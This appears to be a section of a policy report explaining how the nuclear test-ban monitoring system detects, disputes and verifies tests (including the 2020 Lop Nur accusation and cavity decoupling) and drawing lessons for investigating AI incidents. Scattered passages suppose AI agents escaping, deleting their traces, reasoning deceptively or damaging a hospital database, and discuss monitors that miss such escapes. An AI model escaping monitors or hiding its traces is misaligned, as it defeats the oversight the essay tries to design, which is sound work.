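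Using many stations also helps analysts identify a wrong clock. The fastest seismic waves travel about eight kilometres a second below the Earth's crust, so a clock that is three minutes slow would throw off its station's estimated distance from the event by well over a thousand kilometres. With twenty stations, analysts would soon see which one disagreed with the rest. In the imaginary hospital case there were only two clocks, so there was no way to tell from them which was wrong.

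The IDC issues three automatic lists of events before anyone looks at the data. According to CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, the first list is ready within an hour and relies on the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The software then requests data from suitable auxiliary stations and adds infrasound, which travels more slowly, to produce a second list within four hours. A third list, within six hours, includes late data. Another CTBTO description gives the times as two, six and twelve hours.

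Analysts then review every event on the third list. They remove false events, separate events that the software merged, and join events that it split. These corrections cut the number of events by about half. Analysts also search for events that the software missed, which make up about a fifth of the final total. The confirmed events go into the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which the IDC currently aims to deliver within ten days and often delivers in four to six. Once the treaty is in force, the target will be 48 hours.

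Finally, software screens the reviewed events for signs of a natural origin. An earthquake near a station typically produces small P-waves, which compress the rock as they travel, and large S-waves, which arrive later and shake it from side to side. An explosion usually produces large P-waves and small S-waves. A station in South Korea recorded this contrast between North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and a 2002 earthquake in the same region. When an explosion and an earthquake produce body waves of similar size, which travel through the Earth's interior, the explosion also tends to produce weaker surface waves. Depth alone can rule out an explosion, since many earthquakes begin deeper than anyone can drill to place a bomb.

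The software removes events that look natural and leaves the rest in a screened bulletin, but being left there does not make an event suspicious. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, expect 65 to 70 percent of reviewed events to remain after screening. The reviewed bulletins have listed about 760,000 events in 25 years, and the network has detected fewer than a dozen nuclear tests since 1996. Nearly all the remaining events must therefore be harmless ones for which the screening gave no clear answer. If an AI monitoring system flagged most of its logs as "not cleared", its operators would need to explain to governments, before the first crisis, that the label does not mean a log is suspicious.

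The IMS also has a lower limit, which the CTBTO puts at roughly 500 tonnes of TNT. Above that, the network can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear test. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites a more optimistic estimate from the US National Academy of Sciences, that a state wanting 90 percent confidence of evading the seismic network underground would have to keep its test below 100 tons. The first figure concerns identifying an event and the second concerns detecting one, which can take less data. States have argued over events in this range.

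### Proof that an explosion was nuclear

Seismic data can show that something exploded but not that it was a nuclear bomb, because mines and armies also set off large chemical explosions. The CTBTO's *Radionuclide data processing and analysis* calls radioactive debris the "smoking gun".

A particulate station pumps air through a filter for about a day. The filter then rests for about a day while short-lived natural radioactivity dies away, and a detector measures it for about another day. *The radionuclide monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organisation* includes a sample report from a New Zealand station, which began drawing in 19,720 cubic metres of air on 30 December 2000 and had an automatic result three days later. Most radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the energies identify the isotopes on the filter and the count rate shows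 how much of each there is. Software makes the first identification, and analysts check it.

The IDC sorts the results into five levels. Level 1 is ordinary natural background, and level 2 is an unusual amount of it. Level 3 covers man-made isotopes that are normal for the station, such as the traces of the 1986 Chornobyl accident that some European stations still pick up. At level 4 the sample contains a treaty-relevant isotope that is unusual for the station, and at level 5 it contains several, including at least one that nuclear fission produces. The scale depends on each station's history, so the same trace of caesium could be routine in Germany and unusual in the South Pacific.

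The station cuts a level 5 sample in two. One half goes to the nearest certified laboratory and the other to one picked at random, according to *Radionuclide IMS Network QA/QC programme* (Nizamska, Rozmaric and colleagues). The station's host country may exclude up to a quarter of the certified laboratories, so it can avoid a few rivals but cannot choose who examines the sample. The treaty's 16 laboratories include one in China, one in Israel, one belonging to Russia's defence ministry and one at the British organisation that makes nuclear warheads. *Role of the Radionuclide Laboratories in the IMS Network* (Rozmaric, Nizamska and colleagues) reports that 14 of the 16 are certified for particulate samples, but only five for noble gases. The laboratories take regular proficiency tests on known samples, and 95 percent of their particulate results over the past ten years have passed.

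Measurements of a split sample do not always match. The CTBTO compares the station's figure for beryllium-7, a natural isotope found in almost every sample, with a laboratory's. It calculates the percentage difference and the difference divided by the combined uncertainty of the two measurements. In 2023 and 2024, the measurements agreed for 87 percent of routine samples. Of 15 samples that the CTBTO handled as high priority, a group that can include exercises, only eight agreed, two were questionable and five disagreed. Nizamska and colleagues explain that the radioactivity may be unevenly spread through the filter, so that the two halves contain different amounts. They also report that 46 analyses were not completed in those two years, for reasons including customs problems, lost parcels and faulty detectors. Two AI laboratories, by contrast, can receive identical copies of a log, although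 they may still interpret it differently.

Radioactive particles seldom escape from a well-sealed underground test. Xenon is more likely to, because it is a gas that hardly reacts with anything. The noble gas stations measure four radioactive forms of it: xenon-131m, xenon-133, xenon-133m and xenon-135. These decay at different speeds, so the ratio between two of them changes with time. If R₀ is the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 at the start, the ratio after time t is approximately

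R(t) = R₀ × e^(−(λ₁₃₅ − λ₁₃₃)t)

where each λ is the isotope's decay constant, 0.693 divided by its half-life. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours and xenon-133 of about five days, so after one day the ratio falls to less than a fifth of its starting value. This simple version leaves out the new xenon that decaying iodine supplies. An analyst who knows what ratio an explosion produces can work backwards to estimate when it happened.

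Ratios of xenon isotopes also help to distinguish bombs from reactors. A reactor that has run for months has built up the longer-lived isotopes, while a fresh explosion produces relatively more of the short-lived ones. Factories that make medical isotopes are harder to distinguish from bombs because they irradiate uranium for only a few days, so their xenon can resemble a bomb's. To measure normal xenon levels in the air, an EU-funded project placed two mobile detectors in Japan, where the Takasaki station had repeatedly detected the gas.

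A detection alone does not show where the gas came from, so meteorologists feed recorded winds into a computer model and run it backwards from the station. For each place and hour, the model estimates what fraction of any gas released there and then would have reached the sampler. If a seismic event occurred at a place and time consistent with the model's results, the two kinds of evidence support each other. The possible source area usually widens with each day the model goes back, and can cover several countries. Member states have debated how far the treaty covers this kind of modelling.

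### Vienna processes and states judge

The IDC produces bulletins, but member states make the final judgements about what an event was. Under the treaty's Protocol, the IDC's standard products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" (CTBTO, 2023).

Article IV gives every member equal access to all the data, raw and processed. A member may also ask for the techniques the IDC used, so it can repeat the analysis instead of trusting the result. The IDC will apply a country's own screening criteria to the standard bulletins, or install software the country supplies, and does not charge for reasonable requests. It will also help a government investigate a particular event. The resulting analysis counts as that government's own product, but every other member may see it. Countries can add evidence from their own satellites and sensors, provided they obtained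 it in line with international law.

The test-ban treaty distributes monitoring data widely but leaves it to governments to make accusations. Other treaties give the monitoring body a role in reporting problems. Chalmers and Wingo point out that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency must report violations to its director general, and that the secretariat of the Chemical Weapons Convention must tell its governing council about doubts over compliance. The atomic agency's agreements with non-nuclear states also forbid it from publishing what it learns.

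This arrangement makes the IDC easier for rivals to accept, since none of them has to fear a verdict from an international official. But nobody in Vienna has the authority to settle a dispute, and a country with few seismologists may rely on an ally's reading. In practice, the CTBTO does not avoid judgement entirely. Its monitoring director said that research on telling explosions from earthquakes was key to confirming that two small events in Iran in October 2024 were natural, the Seismological Society of America reported. Clearing a country is also a judgement, though a less contentious one than accusing it.

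An AI incident centre could divide the work the same way. Its staff would check signatures, align clocks, match credentials and publish a timeline with its uncertainties. Governments would decide whether the timeline described an attack.

### Questions first, inspectors later

Under the treaty, a government with doubts about an event should first try to clear them up "whenever possible". It has three formal ways to do this. It can ask the other state directly, and that state must reply within 48 hours. It can ask the CTBTO's director-general for any relevant information the secretariat holds. Or it can ask through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. The Council has 24 hours to pass on the question, the other state has 48 hours to answer, and the Council has another 24 to deliver the answer, so the exchange takes at most four days. The Council must tell all other members about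 the question and the reply. A government that finds the answer inadequate can ask for more and then demand a Council meeting.

Any member can also request an on-site inspection without first seeking clarification. It must submit all the data behind the request and estimate the event's place and time, with margins of error. The following deadlines then apply.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Director-general acknowledges the request | 2 hours after receiving it |
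| Director-general informs the state facing inspection | 6 hours after receiving it |
| Director-general informs the Council and all members | 24 hours |
| The accused state explains itself | 72 hours after the director-general asks |
| The Council votes | 96 hours after receiving the request |
| Inspectors reach the country | 6 days after the Council received the request |
| Inspectors begin work in the area | 72 hours after arriving |
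| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval |
| Inspection ends | 60 days after approval, or up to 130 with an extension |

Approval takes at least 30 votes in favour out of 51, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of the whole Council votes within 72 hours to stop it. The accused state may take part in the Council's discussion, but being accused does not give it a vote.

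Inspectors hurry because aftershocks from an underground explosion die away and half of any xenon-133 decays in about five days. They start with relatively unintrusive methods, such as photography, radiation measurements and listening for aftershocks. They may use ground-penetrating radar and other underground surveys after the first 25 days, and drilling needs a separate majority vote.

The rules are meant to protect both sides. The inspection area can't exceed 1,000 square kilometres, the team normally has no more than 40 people in the country, and none of them may come from the accusing or accused state. The accused state may shield sensitive sites that have nothing to do with the inspection, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. It may comment on the draft report within 48 hours, and the director-general must attach its comments.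 If the Council finds a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the accuser pay for the preparations and suspend the accuser's right to request more inspections.

These clarification and inspection procedures will not apply until the treaty enters into force. For now, there is no Executive Council, and member states cannot formally invoke the 48-hour, 96-hour or six-day deadlines. The stations, data sharing, bulletins and laboratory analysis already operate provisionally. The CTBTO has rehearsed inspections, including a five-week exercise in Jordan in 2014 for which it shipped 150 tonnes of equipment, but a rehearsal with a cooperative host does not show how a real suspect would behave. Designers of an AI inquiry can borrow the treaty's timetable as a carefully negotiated proposal that has not yet been tested in a real accusation.

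### Twenty years of practice before the treaty

Scientists from rival states agreed on much of the data system before their governments agreed to ban tests. Console (2025), who represented Italy at the expert meetings, recounts this history in *The GSE Story*.

Early arguments over seismic monitoring went badly. After the first fully contained underground test, in Nevada in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismometers had detected it only up to 400 kilometres away. Scientists protested, and the figure rose to 3,700 kilometres based on a recording from Alaska, which also contained many other signals of about the same size. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, experts discussed a network of about 170 posts that would leave some earthquakes unidentified. The Soviets estimated that 20 of these a year might need inspection, while the Americans estimated 100.

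Expert meetings continued on and off until 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with participants from both Cold War blocs and from countries outside them. The group had to specify the stations, communications and data centres for an international system, but it did not have to agree on whether to ban tests.

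The group divided the data into two levels. Level I contained brief measurements of every detected signal, including its arrival time, amplitude and period. Level II was mainly the full recording, which a country would provide on request for events of particular interest. Limited capacity was at first part of the reason for this division, since stations sent their measurements by telex at about 80 bits a second. But the same division would suit the minimal and full records of an AI incident.

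The group then tested its procedures in three large exercises. In 1984, stations exchanged Level I data, mostly over the links that weather services use. In 1991 they added full recordings, and experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the results. A third exercise began in January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington, and more than 50 countries took part. The group held its last meeting in August 1996, a month before the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty. The prototype centre kept running until February 2000, by which time its reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events. Its software moved to Vienna in stages.

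The exercises mainly used natural earthquakes. Nobody had to confess to anything, so disagreements about when a signal arrived could remain technical. AI laboratories could practise in a similar way by staging failures of harmless agents, using invented data and a model whose weights are already public. They could then check whether their timestamps, identifiers and file formats were compatible before anyone's reputation was at stake.

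### Physical advantages that AI investigators lack

The monitors' greatest advantage is that seismic waves cross borders even when the state that ran the test refuses to answer questions about it. An AI agent, however, leaves traces only on the machines it runs on, the machines it accesses and the networks in between. A carrier in a third country might have logged the connection, but encryption would normally hide what the agent was doing. The agent's chain of thought may never leave the operator's premises.

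A state suspected of testing also does not control most of the sensors. North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no IMS station, yet the network located all six of its announced tests. The Seismological Society of America reports that the uncertainty in the location shrank from about 800 square kilometres to about 100 as more stations came into operation. Even a large country with its own stations, such as Russia or China, would have to contend with recordings from its neighbours. An AI operator, however, controls the transcript from start to finish, and if it withdraws, there may be no independent record of the incident.

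Seismologists can also compare a new event with recordings of old ones. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996, and earthquakes add new recordings every day. The treaty encourages members to report chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more and to help calibrate the stations with planned blasts. Rock beneath a test site behaves much as it did forty years ago, so old recordings remain useful. AI investigators have few well-documented failures to compare, and laboratories replace their models within months. Even the same model's past behaviour may not predict its later behaviour, as OpenAI found after the July breach when it changed the instructions and software around its agents.

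## Why do states still dispute events that the monitors recorded?

Governments have made accusations that were false or that nobody could confirm, even about events whose signals crossed borders. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union argued about the size of explosions that both agreed had happened. Later disputes were about whether there had been a nuclear explosion in the Russian Arctic in 1997, North Korea in 2010 and western China in 2020.

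### The 150-kiloton limit

In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Charges of cheating and mutual distrust kept the treaty out of force until 1990, and each country carried out about 300 more underground tests in the meantime, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German foreign policy institute SWP.

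American analysts measured the magnitude of Soviet tests at distant stations and converted it into a yield with a formula of this kind:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

They knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, so they could work out a and b there. But the rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder and lets more through, so a bomb of the same yield produced a larger magnitude there.

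Seismologists later estimated a at about 3.92 and b at about 0.81 for Nevada, and at about 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. With these numbers, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for that magnitude would get about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. For years, American agencies corrected too little for this difference, and the Reagan administration publicly called several Soviet tests likely violations. Many academic seismologists replied that, with the right correction, the tests were consistent with the limit.

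Both sides needed to measure the yield of a Soviet explosion without relying on a seismic formula. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, Soviet scientists brought instruments to a test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists brought theirs to a test at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The planned yields were between 100 and 150 kilotons. The Americans lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the spreading shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. The two governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests each. A new protocol then gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990.

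An AI inquiry could repeat the original mistake by judging one laboratory's agent with tools tuned on another's. Suppose an American company builds software that flags deceptive reasoning in transcripts, and sets its threshold using American models. The software might flag a Chinese model far more often because the model writes in a different style, even if it is no more deceptive. Rivals could calibrate the software by staging incidents with known causes on each side's systems before anyone uses it to support an accusation.

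### The Kara Sea

On 16 August 1997, stations in northern Europe recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty the year before. American officials already knew of activity at the site and suspected a secret test. Newspapers reported their suspicion within two weeks.

Using arrival times from more stations, seismologists placed the August event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from Russia's test tunnels. They also found what looked like an aftershock, a smaller tremor from the same area about four hours later. Compared with an earlier Soviet nuclear test on the islands, the August event had weaker P-waves relative to its S-waves, as an earthquake would. That November, outside experts advising the CIA concluded that the event had taken place under the sea and was not nuclear.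 There had been activity at the test site, but it was unrelated to the event.

The health ministry in the imaginary hospital case could make the same error by reading too much into the laboratory's admission that it was testing agents on the night the database failed. Laboratories test agents on most nights, so the coincidence would mean little until a credential, an address or a run number connected one of those agents to the hospital. The ministry should look for that connection before it accuses anyone in public.

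### Xenon and barium in May 2010

In May 2010 a South Korean station near the border with the North detected xenon-133 and xenon-135, and a station on the Japanese island of Okinawa detected barium-140 and its decay product, lanthanum-140. Nuclear fission produces all these isotopes. Xenon-135 is short-lived, so its presence suggested a recent release. Barium-140 forms through the decay of a xenon isotope that lasts only seconds, which suggested that the gas had escaped almost at once. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist in radioactive debris, argued in 2012 that North Korea had carried out two small nuclear tests that spring, with yields of 50 to 200 tonnes of TNT. He later revised the argument to a single test on 11 May.

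David Schaff, Won-Young Kim and Paul Richards searched recordings from a station in north-eastern China for the explosion and did not find it. They concluded in 2012 that even a few tonnes, packed tightly into rock near the North Korean test site, would have shown up on the proposed dates. A bomb of the size De Geer suggested could have escaped notice only if North Korea had muffled it. In 2014 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a tiny event on 12 May, which they interpreted as a nuclear explosion of about three tonnes. Kim, Richards and colleagues re-examined it with more recordings and concluded in 2017 that it looked more like a small earthquake.

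This dispute is unresolved. A leak from a reactor or another nuclear facility could also explain the isotopes, but nobody has publicly traced them to one.

An AI inquiry could face a similar conflict if a hospital's server contained commands in an agent's usual style, but the network carrier's logs showed no connection from the laboratory. To weigh the missing connection against the commands, investigators would need to know how often the carrier's logs omit real connections. The two sides could agree on that figure more easily before an incident, when neither would know which answer would help it.

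### The accusation over Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had also been preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes and had muffled its explosions to hide them from seismic stations. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

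The CTBTO (2026) responded the same day. Its head, Robert Floyd, said that the IMS "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, argued that the statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026).

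On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but "a singular explosion". He also ruled out mining blasts and an earthquake, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*.

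Floyd issued a second statement that day. At 09:18 UTC on 22 June 2020, the IMS had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The CTBTO could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why Floyd first reported no suspicious event and then, eleven days later, reported two events of unknown cause. But the statements are compatible, because both give 500 tonnes as the threshold for recognising a test. The network recorded the two tremors but could not classify them because they were far below that threshold. The first statement covered only events large enough to be recognised as a possible test, so it did not rule out smaller ones.

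Still, the first statement was easy to misread because it gave the threshold but did not mention that the network had recorded anything. An AI incident centre could avoid this by using separate phrases for "we recorded nothing", "we recorded something too faint to classify" and "we recorded something and classified it".

### Detection thresholds

A single station can detect a tremor far below the 500-tonne threshold, but analysts usually need several stations to locate it well. According to the CTBTO, the network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton, and better technology has since roughly halved that threshold. Rudaw reports that Floyd said the organisation is "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

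The threshold also depends on the location and on which stations are used. In *Conscious Decoupling*, a podcast recorded before Yeaw gave the details, Stein and the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis put the limit for openly available global networks at about magnitude 3.8, or roughly 100 tonnes. Lewis thought that regional stations could detect events at Lop Nur down to about magnitude 2.2, or roughly one tonne. He had found no event in the public catalogues for that day and concluded that any test must have been very small.

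The station recorded the tremors, but they were not in the catalogues Lewis searched. Catalogues omit many small events. A laboratory's list of security alerts is similarly incomplete, so an empty list does not show that the laboratory's agents did nothing.

### One tremor or two

Floyd's second statement put one event at 40.65° north, 89.22° east and the other at 41.08° north, 89.63° east, about 59 kilometres apart. Osugi puts both points well over 100 kilometres from the test site, but SWP places the event beneath the test site.

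NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18. In a statement that Liang quotes, it cautioned that nobody could locate the source precisely. With one good station, analysts can estimate a tremor's direction from the way its waves cross the instruments, and its distance from the delay between P-waves and S-waves. At 720 kilometres, a four-degree error in direction moves the estimated location by about 50 kilometres.

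The distance between the two points matters because a popular explanation for the pair is an underground explosion followed by a collapse. The explosion leaves or enlarges a cavity, and if the roof falls in, stations record a second tremor. After North Korea's large test in 2017, researchers distinguished the explosion, the collapse and several later earthquakes, the Seismological Society of America reported. SWP believes that the station in Kazakhstan recorded an explosion and a collapse. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that two ordinary earthquakes can also occur this close together in time.

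A cavity collapses where the explosion took place, so the two tremors should have nearly the same location. If the published locations are accurate, the collapse theory is wrong. The theory could still be right if the locations are off by 50 kilometres or more, but errors that large would also make them poor evidence that either tremor came from the test site.

NORSAR found that the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, which fits an explosion. But it warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station recorded them, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated the size of the event at 3 to 15 tonnes. The nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have caused the shaking, and that nothing published about the signal was unique to an explosion,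 a nuclear device or the test site.

### How a cavity can hide an explosion

A tremor equivalent to about 10 tonnes seems too small for the alleged tests of hundreds of tonnes. The United States explains the difference by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in the middle of a large underground cavity. When rock surrounds a bomb tightly, the shock crushes the rock and sends strong waves outward. In a cavity, the hot gas first expands into empty space, and most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure (Ford, 2026, *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*). The walls receive a gentler push, so distant stations record a smaller event.

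The decoupling factor is the real yield divided by the yield suggested by the seismic signal. The highest factor on record, 70, came from an American test in Mississippi, in a salt dome cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies that put the factor for harder rock at 20 to 40. Chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities have reached only about 5 to 10, according to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform*.

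The table multiplies these factors by three estimates of the apparent yield. The 10-tonne estimate is Yeaw's and assumes a nuclear device packed tightly into hard rock. The other two are the ends of NORSAR's range.

| Apparent yield | Real yield in a tunnel (× 5–10) | In a cavity in hard rock (× 20–40) | In a cavity in salt (× 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 15–30 tonnes | 60–120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
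| 10 tonnes | 50–100 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 75–150 tonnes | 300–600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

The tremor could have come from a test of hundreds of tonnes if China had dug a cavity suited to muffling the blast, a technique called decoupling. Analysts disagree about the geology. Liang says China's earlier tests took place in granite or other rock. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, describes the site as built into a salt lake and well suited to decoupling.

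SWP argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the experiments the treaty allows are smaller. But that yield assumes the explosion was decoupled. Without that assumption, the same signal fits about five tonnes of ordinary explosive, by Yeaw's own conversion.

Hiding a test this way is also difficult. Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Digging it would produce more than 30,000 cubic metres of rubble, and Lewis expects other countries would notice a giant excavation. Kitov adds that gas may seep out through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test. Osugi points out that nobody has announced any radioactive traces from June 2020.

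The decoupling argument is hard to test because a faint signal counts as evidence of good concealment, and no signal at all would suggest better concealment. Accusations against an AI laboratory could become just as hard to test if a ministry took every gap in the logs as proof that the agent had deleted its traces. The accuser should therefore have to identify evidence that concealment would not have removed, such as rubble, xenon or a carrier's connection record.

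### What later analyses added

Kitov searched the IMS recordings of 21 to 23 June 2020 again with a more sensitive method. Kitov's software slides the recording of an earlier event along the new data and measures how well the shapes match, instead of looking for a jump in signal strength. This can lower the detection threshold about tenfold. Kitov used 76 earlier events from the region as templates.

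The search produced 30 candidate events in the three days, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin listed only one, a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38 UTC that Kitov considers too strong to be the alleged test. Twenty of the 30 candidates occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, and Kitov suspects most of them came from open-pit mines and other industry.

An event's absence from the bulletin is therefore weak evidence that it did not happen, since Kitov finds the bulletin complete for this region only down to about magnitude 4. The candidates do not establish what happened at 09:18, because Kitov does not identify any of them as the disputed pair and no analyst has reviewed them. The method also works best when a template comes from within a few kilometres of the new event, so it could miss an explosion in a place with no earlier recordings.

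Recordings of real tests would make better templates, but China's documented tests were far larger. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten between 1990 and 1996. Even the smallest shook the ground more than 100 times as strongly as a magnitude 2.75 event. The comparison works well for larger events. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) reports that a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site resembled the region's past earthquakes more than its past tests.

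The United States has since tried to create the missing reference. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the country set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect decoupled explosions. China has little reason to accept the results, since the United States ran the experiment alone, months after accusing it. Moreover, the quarrel over the 150-kiloton limit began because analysts had applied measurements from Nevada to rock in Central Asia.

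Other evidence has not settled the matter either. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one of the site's tunnel areas from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change, but they note that the site is large and that a test might leave no visible trace. Ford, who once held DiNanno's post and supports small American nuclear tests, finds the accusation credible, mainly because American officials also described China's preparations, which they could hardly have learned about from seismic data. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had further intelligence.

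China could probably do the most to resolve the question. Richards, who also worked on the 2010 case, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have more detailed recordings from their own network, which is largely closed to outsiders. In August 2026, SWP still considered the seismic evidence inconclusive, but urged Germany to take the accusation seriously, partly because China had offered no convincing alternative explanation.

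### Why the same evidence can leave rivals apart

Two governments can study the same recording, reason correctly and still disagree. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how. It uses odds, the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if guilty ÷ probability of the evidence if innocent)

Suppose two governments agree that a seismic signal is three times as likely if a country has carried out a secret test as if it has not. The first government is the country's ally and initially thought a test 10 percent likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or 25 percent. The second government is a rival and started at 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1, so it moves to 27 to 1, or about 96 percent.

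Suppose an ally of an accused country thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is guilty, while a rival thinks there is a 90 percent chance. If a monitor records evidence that is three times as likely if the country is guilty as if it is innocent, the ally's estimate should rise to 25 percent and the rival's to about 96 percent. The ally would still think the country is probably innocent, and the rival would be nearly certain that it is guilty. To raise the ally's estimate from 10 to 90 percent, the evidence would have to be 81 times as likely if the country is guilty. Four independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the first, would be enough. But four features of one faint recording are not independent, since the same noise could have distorted them all.

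The rule also shows how much a government should change its estimate when a monitor detects nothing. If a network catches 95 percent of large tests, never raises a false alarm, and detects nothing, a government that had put the chance of a large test at 50 percent should lower it to about 5 percent. If the network catches only 2 percent of very small tests, the same result should lower the estimate for a small test from 50 percent to only 49.5 percent. China cited the CTBTO's first statement as if it were strong evidence against a test, as in the first example, but for an explosion of the size that NORSAR estimated, it was closer to the weak evidence in the second.

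A laboratory whose monitors flagged nothing on the night of an incident should therefore also report how often those monitors miss an escape. If they catch only three escapes in ten, the lack of a flag should lower the estimated probability of an escape from 50 percent to only about 41 percent.

Real rivals would also disagree about the ratio of three. Yeaw thought an earthquake could not have produced the Lop Nur signal, while NORSAR thought one could. To measure the ratio, seismologists would need to count how often small earthquakes and muffled explosions in similar rock produce such strong P-waves. They have recordings of plenty of earthquakes but hardly any muffled explosions. AI laboratories are better placed because they can stage hundreds of agent escapes and botched software updates on test servers and count how often each leaves a particular trace.

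Rival states and laboratories would have to agree on the method of counting before a real incident, because once the logs are open, each side can see which method favours it. In 1988 the Americans and Soviets chose their instruments before either bomb went off, but the analysts in the Lop Nur case chose their methods after the accusation, when everyone knew which result would help whom.

Political motives influence both what governments first believe and what they are later willing to admit. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, so evidence of Chinese tests would help justify American ones. China called the accusation that it had tested a pretext for American testing. But China has carried out only 45 declared tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to gain from testing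 in secret and denying it.

Before opening the logs after an AI incident, each side could write down which findings would change its mind and give a neutral party a commitment to the list. A government could still reject the result, but other countries could see that it had abandoned its own criteria.

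## How can a log kept by the accused party be trusted?

Once governments have agreed on what would count as proof, they still need to know that the accused party could not have rewritten the evidence. In the imaginary hospital case, the most important logs are on the laboratory's own servers. Arms controllers had the same problem in the 1970s, when the United States wanted to place seismometers on Soviet soil to watch for secret nuclear tests. Sandia Technology's *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes an unattended seismic station that Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, built in the late 1970s for use inside another country. The host country would control the ground around such a station and the line that carried its data out.

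Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, spent much of his career on this problem, and he assumed that both sides would cheat if they could. According to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*, Lund University later called him "the father of authentication".

### What each party needs from the data

The monitor, here the United States, needs to know that each reading came from its own instrument and that nobody changed it on the way. The host needs to read everything the instrument sends out of its territory, in case it is also being used for spying. If the host calls a reading a forgery, a third party, such as a neutral government, needs a way to decide who is right.

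Encrypting everything would satisfy only the monitor. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how encryption can show where a message came from. The instrument adds some agreed digits to each reading and encrypts the whole message with a secret key. If the agreed digits are 16 zeros, a message forged without the key has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in them. But the host sees only scrambled digits and has no reason to believe that they contain only seismic data.

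An ordinary cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If the monitor gave the host the key in advance, the host could replace the recording of a nuclear test with a fake one that shows no test. The monitor could hand over each key after sending the message, but then the host would discover any smuggled information too late to stop it.

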